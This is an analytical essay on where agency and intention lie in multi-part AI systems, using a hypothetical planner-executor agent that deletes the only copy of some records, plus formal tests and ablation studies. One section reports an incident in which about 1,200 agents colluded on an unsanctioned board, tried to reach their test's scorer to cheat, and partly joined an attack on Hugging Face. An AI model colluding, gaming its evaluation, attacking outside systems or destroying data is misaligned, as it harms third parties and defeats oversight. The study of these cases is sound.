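In the last row, "Folder 7 is the only copy" and "deletion is permanent" are consistent, so this is not a case of the discursive dilemma. The system never concluded that deleting the folder would destroy the records for good. Pettit mentions that a group could avoid contradictions by refusing to work out what its views imply, but he assumes that groups won't do this. The archive agent doesn't work out what its views imply because of how its engineers divided up the information.

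What the whole system intended depends partly on what it knew. Courts face a similar problem in deciding what a company knows. If the system knows everything that any of its parts has received, it knew it was permanently destroying the only copy. Under a stricter rule, the system knows two facts together only if some decision within it could draw on both. The stricter rule predicts behavior better, because pooling the facts would lead us to expect an agent that cared about the records to leave the folder alone, and the system deleted it. So the system may have intended to cut the bill by deleting folder 7, but it did not intend to destroy the only copy.

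A less demanding definition makes it easier for the whole to qualify. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as having "functional agency" if it acts towards an objective using information from its environment, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails because it has no model of outcomes and can't adapt. In the archive agent, the executor supplies the actions, the planner connects deletions to savings, and the loop through the runtime lets the system adapt.

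In a position paper that draws on research from several other fields, Miehling and colleagues argue that interaction between simple agents can give the whole system abilities that its members lack. They also think a language model has each of the three features to some degree, so the planner might have a little functional agency by itself. The definition of functional agency covers only the choice of means, so a system can meet it while pursuing a goal that somebody else has set.

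### Whether group agency is too cheap

If it takes so little to be an agent, many things will qualify. Searle raised this objection to the systems reply in 1980. One can describe a stomach as taking in information, processing it and producing an output, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) answers a similar worry about chess computers and thermostats. List suggests treating a system as an agent that makes choices only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than a description without agency would. A rule that assigns a move to each position explains the chess computer equally well, so we don't need to credit it with choices. But we can rarely explain what people do without mentioning what they believe and want, and an AI system could be complex enough for the same to be true of it.

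List's view resembles Dennett's, except that List treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. He also holds that the agent is the whole AI system, not the computer that runs it, just as the person, not the brain, makes choices.

It is doubtful that the archive agent meets this standard. The planner wrote a line, the runtime passed it on, and the executor made a call, which fully explains the deletion. The case would be stronger if the system compressed other folders when it found folder 7 locked, stopped when the storage company cut its prices, and carried on when an engineer replaced the executor. "It is trying to get the bill down to $7,000" would predict all of this, whereas an explanation in terms of its parts would have to change each time.

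### Whether the parts explain everything

A critic could say that the whole system never adds anything, because anyone who knows how the three modules voted and which procedure the runtime follows can work out that the system will delete the folder.

Talking about the group's beliefs can also be misleading. Suppose module A has instructions to prevent deletions and information about the premise-centred procedure. It could then report that the folder is in use, even after finding that it isn't. The system would record a false belief, which we could explain only by mentioning module A's aim.

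List answers the general point by saying that a system can be described correctly at several levels. A complete account of someone's neurons wouldn't make it false that she raised her arm to vote. He counts an agent's mental state as the cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without that state and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances.

The two-premise vote shows why this can favour the whole. Each module can judge the premises in four ways, so the three modules have 64 possible combinations of judgements. Sixteen of these lead a premise-centred runtime to delete the folder, and in six of the sixteen only one module favours deletion. The executor would have made the same call if the system had settled on deletion through any of the other fifteen combinations, but not if the system hadn't settled on deletion. The system's decision therefore explains the call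 better than the exact pattern of votes does.

This reply doesn't deal with the dishonest module. In that case, we need to explain the pattern of votes, and an engineer who looked only at the system's recorded beliefs would miss the fault. Explanations at both levels are useful, and the better one depends on what we need to explain.

Another objection is that a group is only its members' puppet. For this reason, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think their Reality Requirement rules out corporations. List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations are not puppets, because they act for reasons of their own.

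Pettit's unanimous case supports Hess up to a point. When all three modules oppose deletion and the system deletes the folder, no module's desire for the deletion explains it. One could answer that the members of a human group want the result of their procedure to stand, whatever it is. That answer is less convincing for three language models that may have no information about the procedure. A system of voting modules could therefore meet the requirement more easily than a company could.

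### The motives of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

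To find out why agents took part, AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts tagged every motive they found in the reasoning, and most agents had several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
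| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were working on in the test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The analysts also labelled each agent with a main motive. For about 60% of agents, this was understanding or reaching the scorer, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

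Wijk and colleagues worried that the analysts' summaries exaggerated how coordinated the agents were, which is another reason for caution about collective motives. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

All the motives in the table belong to individual agents. When it starts to rain in a park, everyone may run to the same shelter without the crowd having an intention of its own. Similarly, the 97 agents that wanted to know about the scorer could each have wanted this without the group intending anything. Even the wish to help the collective is an individual's motive, just as a football fan's wish for her team to win is her own.

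Still, the agents did more than pursue the same aim separately. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing their tasks to get information for the others. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." Another agent, which still had a large budget, hesitated to end its run for an experiment. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed after reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero. In each case, an individual agent had to accept the pressure from the group.

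Some of the activity on the board also resembled the roles Bratman gives to intentions. A decision on the board could rule out an individual's option. One agent considered emailing a researcher for access to some data and asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first dropped it. Projects could also outlast the agents that began them. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer later directed much of the work.

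The board had something like a shared belief. Agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, and they passed this on to new arrivals. OpenAI was not running any such check, but the belief motivated much of what the agents did together.

This differs from Pettit's case, where a group adopts a view that most of its members reject. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, and almost all of the 100 in the sample had a motive that would explain joining. The agents also seem to have shared an aim before they became a group. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal model, which could help explain why their motives were so similar.

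The evidence therefore suggests that the agents had individual intentions with a common aim, and that some commitments may have belonged to the group. To test whether the group was committed to the attack, one could remove its coordinators and see whether other agents took over. Something like this happened early on 12 July, when the runs of all eleven agents that the analysts had identified as the main coordinators ended. Activity fell sharply, but a large share of the other agents stopped at about the same time, so the drop doesn't show whether the group could have replaced its coordinators.

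## Can a formal test find where the agent begins and ends?

People who debate whether the planner, the character or the whole system is the agent usually start with a candidate and ask whether it qualifies. Some researchers have instead proposed running a fixed series of experiments on a system and using the results to work out which parts of it are agents and what those agents aim at.

The experiments use causal diagrams. A causal diagram has a variable for each thing that could turn out in more than one way, and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. A simple diagram of the archive example would be:

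```
planner's line  →  executor's call  →  folder 7  →  bill
```

To find out where the arrows go, an experimenter intervenes on one variable and sees which others change. Intervening means setting the variable's value by hand instead of leaving it to its usual causes. If she deletes folder 7 herself, the bill falls but the planner's line stays the same, so there is an arrow from folder 7 to the bill but none to the planner's line.

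### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that charges the most profitable price counts as an agent because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't count, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

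This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but it depends on what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it does. An earlier proposal counted a system as an agent if mentioning a goal shortened the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this proposal considers only actual behaviour, so something like the rock could qualify by accident.

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30%. If an experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left.

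To represent such changes, the diagram pairs each variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for its reward is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. An ordinary intervention might put the mouse on the left square once, while an intervention on a mechanism changes the rules for the whole experiment, in a way the mouse can find out about.

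The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose the variables, and find a way to measure and change each of them and its mechanism.
2. Take the variables and mechanisms two at a time. Hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds.
3. Where one mechanism responds to another, run two further checks. Cut the changed variable off from everything it affects, and see whether the response continues. Then cut the responding variable off from everything it affects, and see whether the response stops.
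4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a goal and the one at its end a decision. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse's policy responds to a change in where the cheese is likely to be. The mouse would have no reason to respond if its choice no longer moved it anywhere. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so the response can't depend on such effects, and getting the cheese is therefore a goal. The policy also responds to how slippery the ice is, but only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse were equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stood, it could ignore the ice, so its position is only a means.

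Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions, goals and agents under certain assumptions. Two of these are that each agent always chooses the best policy for its goals and that it never switches between equally good policies for no reason.

### Running the test on the archive agent

Suppose the storage company starts charging for deleted folders until the end of the contract. Deleting folder 7 no longer lowers the bill, but compressing it still does. The runtime adds the new terms to the planner's input, and the planner writes "compress folder 7" instead. The planner's policy has adapted to a change in how its actions affect the bill.

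Now suppose the executor is the ten lines of code that submit whatever they receive. To test it separately, the experimenter has to hold the planner's policy fixed, so the planner still writes "delete folder 7". The code submits the deletion, as it would whatever the price, so it fails the test. If she had let the planner adapt, the executor would have submitted a different call and might have seemed to adapt too.

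A language model in the executor's role would also fail the test for the goal of cutting the bill if its input never mentioned the bill. But suppose the storage company swaps two functions, so that "archive" now deletes a folder and "delete" archives it, and the executor receives the new manual. If it responds to "delete folder 7" by calling "archive", it has adapted to get rid of the folder. By the test, the executor would then count as an agent whose goal is to remove folder 7, which fits the earlier conclusion that such an executor could intend to delete the folder but not to cut the bill.

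Training can reverse the fixed executor's result. Suppose the firm replaces the ten lines with a small model that chooses its own calls, and trains it by trial and error with a reward for every dollar saved. If the firm had trained it under the new contract terms, it would have learned to compress folders instead of deleting them. The executor and its training process together therefore pass the test. The trained model alone will usually fail, because after training stops it will keep deleting folders even if the contract terms change.

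Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for thermostats. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The researchers think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. By this reasoning, even the ten lines of code pass the test if we include their programmer, though the programmer's goal was to have calls submitted correctly, not to save the firm money.

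The planner may not pass the test after all, because it could fail the last check in step 3. Suppose the runtime files the plan in a report that nobody will act on, and the planner's prompt mentions this. A system that cared only about the bill would have no reason to adjust the plan to the new terms. A language model would probably adjust it anyway, as it would when answering any question about storage costs. The arrow from the bill to the planner would then fail the check, and the test would not count the planner as deciding anything for the sake of the bill.

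Someone who thinks the planner is an agent could reply that the diagram leaves out its real goal. If the planner's developers rewarded plans that graders liked, the line it writes affects its grade whether or not anyone carries out that line. Adding the grade and the training process to the diagram might make the planner count as an agent again, but its goal would be to write plans that graders like.

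### One agent or two

In a common design for learning systems, a critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an actor chooses an action using these estimates. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in the detailed diagram of such a system. The actor aims for a high estimate and the critic for an accurate one. Neither aims for the reward itself, although the system as a whole clearly does.

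If we leave the critic and its estimates out of the diagram, the procedure finds a single agent that acts to get the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate descriptions of the same system. Here too the whole has an aim that none of its parts has, though unlike Pettit's examples it involves no voting.

The procedure can also find too few agents. In one example, a person and a robot helper share a goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is. The procedure finds one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. They suggest that checking what each decision-maker can recall might distinguish such agents. The procedure would also merge the archive agent's planner and executor if both had the bill as their goal. The recall check seems promising there, because the executor has no access to the inventory the planner used.

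The results also depend on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of a blueprint, the thermometer someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the readings makes it the goal.

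The same thing happens with the archive agent if its executor is the ten lines of code and its planner passes both checks.

| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's line, executor's call, folder 7, bill | Planner's line | Bill |
| Executor's call, folder 7, bill | Executor's call | Bill |
| Planner's line, executor's call, folder 7 | Planner's line | Folder 7 |

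In the middle row, the executor's call now counts as a decision even though the code has not changed. This diagram omits the planner, so the mechanism for the call includes everything that leads up to it, and the planner's adaptation appears as a change in the calls.

### A formula for intention

Deleting folder 7 cut the bill and destroyed the records. The planner's line caused both, and a definition of intention should distinguish the aim from the side effect. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) do this by asking what the agent would choose if an outcome were going to happen anyway.

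In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

The formal definition compares the policy π that the agent followed with an alternative π̂:

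```
E[U | π]  ≤  E[U | π̂, with Y fixed at the values π would give it]
```

E[U] is the agent's expected utility, which measures how good the agent expects the results to be by its own standards, and Y is a set of outcomes. The inequality holds if the alternative would be at least as good for the agent once the agent no longer had to bring about Y. The agent intended an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set that satisfies the inequality and no smaller part of that set satisfies it.

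Ward and colleagues use sets because people can have several reasons for one act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and none of these reasons would have been enough on its own. She intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because the inequality holds without it in the set.

To apply this to the archive agent, suppose its utility is the number of dollars it saves each month. Deleting folder 7 saves $3,200 compared with doing nothing.

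| Outcome guaranteed even if the agent does nothing | Savings from doing nothing | Did the agent intend it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bill is $6,800 | $3,200 | Yes |
| Folder 7 is gone | $3,200 | Yes, as a means |
| The records are unreadable for good | $0 | No |

In the last row, we can imagine that a fault has corrupted the files but the folder still takes up space. The agent would still have to delete the folder to save anything, so the loss of the records was a side effect.

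The earlier argument that the whole system did not intend the loss depended on the system's ignorance, but this result does not. Under Ward and colleagues' formula, a system with both facts about folder 7 in a single prompt would still not intend the loss if it deleted the folder only for the savings. Ward and colleagues note that they are defining what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect insurance on it. A system that had both facts and deleted the folder anyway might count as indirectly intending the loss.

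### Inferring intentions from behaviour

The formula requires a utility and a set of beliefs, which are hard to find inside a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that relies only on the system's behaviour. The experimenter fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the system acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for a system that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

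They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, now an old model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. But the user had now also told the model what the instructions were for, which may be why it refused. Ward and colleagues also consider another interpretation, that GPT-4 understood the instructions all along and the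 explicit mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

An engineer could use this method on each part of the archive agent. She could tell the planner that the bill has already fallen to $6,800, and tell the executor that folder 7 is already gone. If each then stops, the planner intended the savings and the executor intended the deletion. The ten lines of code would submit the call regardless. An intention to destroy the records would be harder to test for. If she told the planner that the records were already unreadable, it might stop because the message reminded it that they mattered. The definition would then wrongly treat the loss of the records as the planner's aim.

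### Best outcomes and alternatives

Ward and colleagues' formula builds on one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In the earlier definition, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if O, or a larger set that includes it, satisfies the following condition and no smaller part of that set does:

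```
Σ Pr(s)·u(a, s)  ≤  max Σ Pr(s)·u(a′, s, with O as a would leave it)
```

Here *s* stands for each situation the agent considers possible, Pr(*s*) is its probability, and *u* is the agent's utility. The maximum is over a "reference set" of alternative actions *a′* that we choose to compare with *a*. The agent intends to bring about a particular value of O if it intends to affect O, considers that value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better.

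The loss of the records is again a side effect, because even if it were guaranteed, doing nothing would still be worse than deleting them. The definitions differ in how they treat luck. Suppose there is a small chance that the storage company will cancel this month's whole bill, whatever the agent does. The best possible bill is then $0, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the agent intends a bill of $0 and not one of $6,800. Ward and colleagues' definition gives a clearly better answer because it fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's choice matters. By that definition, the agent intends the $6,800 bill in an ordinary month and does not intend the cancellation.

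What the agent intends also depends on the reference set. Suppose deleting folder 7 and compressing it would both meet the firm's target, but compression would slow down searches. The agent wants to meet the target and keep searches fast, and gets nothing extra for saving more than the target. It deletes the folder to meet the target when deletion is compared with doing nothing, and to keep searches fast when deletion is compared with compression. Both answers make sense because "Why did it delete the folder?" can mean "Why did it do anything?" or "Why didn't it compress the folder instead?"

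The choice of variables matters here too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, that person intends the death. They suggest that a single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man being hit and surviving.

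Similarly, a model with one variable for "folder 7 and its records are gone" would make the loss of the records intentional. This would be a poor model of the archive planner, which has good reason to distinguish deletion from permanent loss because its input leaves open whether the storage service keeps deleted folders for a month.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also hold that an agent intends an action only if it could have done something else, since nobody says that a person with epilepsy intended to have a seizure. When the ten lines of code receive "delete folder 7", they can do only one thing, so the call was not intentional. An executor that can refuse meets this condition.

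### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who measures a system's agency must first make some choices, which they call a reference frame. They take four conditions from earlier work on agency and argue that each requires its own choice.

| Condition for agency | What the observer has to choose | A question this raises for the archive agent |
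| --- | --- | --- |
| It has a boundary | Where the system ends | Is the stored goal part of the planner? |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables the causal model includes | Is the planner's line in the diagram? |
| It has a goal | Which goals count as meaningful | Does the fixed executor have the goal of submitting calls? |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | Does a planner adapt if it only follows one fixed rule? |

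The last condition complicates the planner's result. When the storage company changes its terms, the planner's trained parameters stay the same, and so does the rule that leads from a prompt to a plan. The planner writes a different plan only because its prompt is different. We could call this adaptation, or one fixed policy applied to two inputs. In the terms of Kenton and colleagues, the planner passes if the new prompt is simply how the change reaches it. It may fail if the prompt is a separate variable in the diagram, because its policy then already covers both cases.

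Goals are a problem because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can have that as its goal, and a rock can have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such cases, we need a further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to successful prediction. Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical, without a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame.

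### Moving the boundary

*Cartesian Frames*, a mathematical theory by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), deals with the boundary directly. A Cartesian frame divides a set of possible worlds W into the contributions of an agent and its environment:

```
C = (A, E, ·)     where  · : A × E → W
```

A is the set of actions available to the agent, E is the set of states the environment could be in, and the dot is a function that gives the world resulting from each pair of action and state. A frame with few options can be written as a table. The table below assumes that deletion is permanent and that the executor can refuse an instruction.

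| | Executor carries out the instruction | Executor refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner writes "delete folder 7" | Records lost | Records safe |
| Planner writes "compress folder 7" | Records safe | Records safe |

If the planner is the agent, its options are the rows, and the executor is part of its environment. If we swap rows and columns, the executor becomes the agent and the planner becomes part of the environment. We could also treat the two as a team with four joint options. Garrabrant and colleagues use "externalizing" to mean moving some of a team's members into the environment, and they call the remaining member a subagent of the team.

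The choice of boundary affects what the agent controls. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent controls whether something happens if it has one option that guarantees it and another that rules it out, whatever the environment does. By this definition, only the team controls whether the records are lost. The planner can rule out the loss by writing "compress folder 7", but it cannot guarantee the loss, because the executor might refuse. The executor can rule out the loss by refusing, but it cannot guarantee the loss, because the planner might write "compress".

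If we replace the executor with the ten lines of code, the right-hand column disappears. The planner can now guarantee the loss as well as prevent it, so it has control by itself. The executor has only one option, so it controls nothing. In this precise sense, a fixed executor is the planner's instrument, while one that can refuse is more like a partner.

The theory also describes commitment. An agent that has ruled out one of its options is a subagent of the agent it was before, with the same environment and fewer options. This resembles Bratman's idea that an intention rules out incompatible options, though the theory leaves out the other two roles he gives intentions.

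A Cartesian frame describes what an agent could do, but not what it will do or what it wants. Mathematically, we can put the storage service in the agent's place, with "keep a copy" and "keep no copy" as its options. We still need a test like the one in *Discovering Agents* to find out whether anything inside a boundary chooses between its options for a reason.

### Agents made of agents

Some recent agent software allows the same division at several levels. *MyAG* (2026) describes a framework in which a complete agent system can be one component of a larger one. For a task like finding a paper online and analysing it, an engineer could build one system for the web and another for files, and put both inside a third. All three might use the same language model, but each has its own components and workflow.

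The archive agent's planner could itself be a system of this kind, with its own planner and executor that look up prices before writing "delete folder 7". In a diagram of the larger system, the archive agent's planner might be a single variable with the bill as its goal. In a more detailed diagram, its inner executor might have no goal beyond fetching prices. We can keep dividing the system this way as long as there are parts to test.

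Mathematically, the division can go further. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and combines agents by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. It proves that any agent can be split into any number of different subagents whose average is the original agent.

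An agent that gives deletion and compression a probability of 50% each could consist of two equally weighted subagents, one favouring deletion by 80% to 20% and the other favouring compression by the same margin. The margin could also be 90% to 10%. The agent's probabilities fit both descriptions, so they cannot show which subagents are there, if any. This is a serious problem for someone looking for agents inside a single neural network, but less serious for a modular agent, because an engineer can test the planner and executor separately.

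The same work shows that a subagent can suit its parent and still conflict with a larger group. For example, a person may work well with her colleagues even though her desire to sleep conflicts with the group's goal of getting more done. So a well-behaved agent may have components that would not be well behaved as members of the larger system.

### Relative or arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument shows that an observer has to choose one, but not that every choice is equally good. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are correct, and which one matters depends on whether we want to know when she will reach the dining car or the next city.

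*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly treats an agent as something that exists at a chosen scale of description, where it holds together over time and can affect what happens outside it. Choosing the scale does not settle whether a candidate is an agent, because an experiment at any given scale may show that the candidate has no such effect.

Where agency lies in the archive example therefore depends on the question we ask, but it is not arbitrary. If we ask which part would act differently once deletion stopped saving money, the answer is the planner, provided that the runtime passes on the new terms. If we ask which part could have stopped the deletion, the answer also includes any executor that can refuse.

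A frame can also be wrong for its purpose. Suppose an engineer leaves the planner out of her diagram and finds that the executor's calls are aimed at lowering the bill. If she concludes that the executor's ten lines of code are the problem and replaces them with another program that submits whatever it receives, the deletions will continue. Her diagram correctly showed that something leading up to the calls was pursuing savings, but she could not tell which part because the diagram omitted the planner.

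Goals are more open to disagreement. No experiment would refute the claim that the ten lines of code have the goal of submitting whatever they receive, but the claim predicts nothing that we could not predict by reading the code.

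## Can experiments show which component drives the behaviour?

An engineer can test which part of an agent matters most by pairing several planners with several executors and comparing the results. In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this on 84 tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. They tested 23 pairings, each with both models from the same family (GPT, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek), and ran each pairing five times.

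### Swapping planners and executors

The planner in these tests could read the accounts or calendars but not change them. It wrote a list of steps and specified the tool and values to use in each. The executor had instructions to carry out the steps in order, without skipping or adding any, and to report back. The planner could then revise the plan.

For three of the families, the results include all four combinations of two models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each combination completed.

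| First model, second model | First in both roles | Second as executor only | Second as planner only | Second in both roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6 | 33.8 | 40.8 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini | 57.7 | 48.7 | 71.8 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner lowers performance more than a weak executor does. The Gemini and GPT results support this. When Gemini 2.5 Flash fills both roles, replacing the planner with the older model lowers the score by 31 points, while replacing the executor lowers it by 24. With GPT-5-nano as the planner, the larger executor even did worse than the small one. The DeepSeek results do not support the conclusion, since all four scores are within four points of each other, which is not much more than the variation between repeated runs.

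A weak executor can also greatly reduce an agent's success rate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor lowered the rate from 69.0% to 48.6%. All these models are old by late 2026, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages. The instructions may partly explain the pattern, because an executor that must follow the plan exactly has few chances to improve on it.

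Dong and colleagues also varied which parts kept a record of earlier steps. Giving the planner a record raised success in all nine pairings, by 11 to 34 points. Giving the executor its own record as well changed success by less than five points in the GPT and DeepSeek pairings, and they conclude that executor memory doesn't affect performance.

One of the Gemini pairings is hard to reconcile with that. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the executor, the success rate was 57.5% when only the planner had a record, 67.6% when each had its own, and 79.6% when they shared one. The researchers also never tested an executor with a record and a planner without one, a setup in which the executor's record might have made up for the planner's lack of one.

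The memory tests allowed more rounds of planning and execution than the main experiment, which is the reported reason for their different scores. GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini, for example, completed 85.2% of tasks in the memory tests and 69.4% in the main experiment. The runtime's limit on rounds can therefore affect scores more than the choice of executor does.

### Removing the split or changing one side

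Swapping models leaves the division between planner and executor in place. To find out whether the division itself helps, researchers compare a divided agent with one that plans as it acts.

Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AblateCell*, built an agent that reruns published biology software, then removes the software's components one at a time to see which ones matter. They tested their own agent the same way. Without the split between planner and executor, it completed 65.4% of its tasks instead of 88.9%, and its average cost rose from $6.30 to $9.80. They attribute the drop to the undivided agent's difficulty managing its context and keeping planning separate from execution.

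When Xia and colleagues replaced the agent's method of choosing the next experiment with random choice, the agent still completed 88.1% of its tasks, but the share of the biology software's most important components that it identified fell from 93.3% to 53.3%. Removing the split had hardly affected that share. Which part of the agent matters most therefore depends on whether we measure task completion or correct answers.

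Dividing an agent can also make it perform worse when its model is strong. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) compared an undivided agent, which chose each action after seeing the result of the last, with a divided one, which wrote a full plan and then carried it out. While planning, the divided agent used another model's guesses about what each tool would return. On 24 tasks, with the fairly weak gpt-oss-120b as the planning model, the undivided agent scored 36.1 out of 100 and the divided one scored between 36.4 and 42.4, depending on which model made the guesses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the undivided agent scored 56.6 and the divided one scored between 49.3 and 52.1.

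The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the agent, because the divided agent also had the simulated results. More importantly, Ganapavarapu and Patel switched off plan revision to save money, so the divided agent could not change its plan when a step failed, while the undivided one could adapt at every step.

The ranking also depends on how the agents are scored. The undivided Claude agent made about 30 tool calls per task, and the divided one seven or eight. When Ganapavarapu and Patel included efficiency in the score, the divided agent scored at least 59.0 and the undivided one 52.9. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) similarly finds that the best planning method to impose on agents differs between benchmarks and models.

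Other experiments change only the planner or only the executor. In *LoongFlow* (2025), an agent working on a circle-packing problem stalled at a score below 0.96 without its planner, and took an average of 14.67 hours to reach its best solutions, compared with 9.67 hours with the planner. The choice of executor also affected the score, and the highest, 0.998, came from an executor that could switch between answering in one turn and working over several.

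Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PLAN-AND-PATCH*, paired two kinds of planner with the same executor. One wrote its plans word by word, and the other filled in many words at once. After training on household and crafting tasks, the two had similar success rates, but the second took 39% to 46% less time to write a plan. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) similarly reports that changing only how the plan was executed cut the number of tokens by 21% to 26% and made no significant difference to success.

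The part may still play a role in success despite such results. A plane needs a pilot, even though swapping one competent pilot for another makes little difference to whether it arrives.

It also helps to check what a component does before drawing conclusions from its name. In *SkillsInjector*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that removing their planner lowered success on customer-service tasks by 10 to 14.5 points. But this planner only selects which written guides the agent sees, and the agent works out the steps itself.

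### Dividing the credit

Upgrading both Gemini models gained about 35 points, but upgrading only the planner gained 11 and upgrading only the executor gained 4. We need a rule for dividing the remaining 20 or so points before we can say how much the planner contributed.

Suppose the firm in the archive example tries a weak and a strong model in each role and counts how often the agent meets its savings target without losing anything important. The success rates are invented.

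| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak planner | 30% | 35% |
| Strong planner | 60% | 85% |

If the firm upgrades the planner first, the planner adds 30 points and the executor then adds 25. If it upgrades the executor first, the executor adds 5 and the planner then adds 50. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group, averages what each member adds over all the possible orders:

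```
planner's share   =  ½ (60 − 30) + ½ (85 − 35)  =  40 points
executor's share  =  ½ (35 − 30) + ½ (85 − 60)  =  15 points
```

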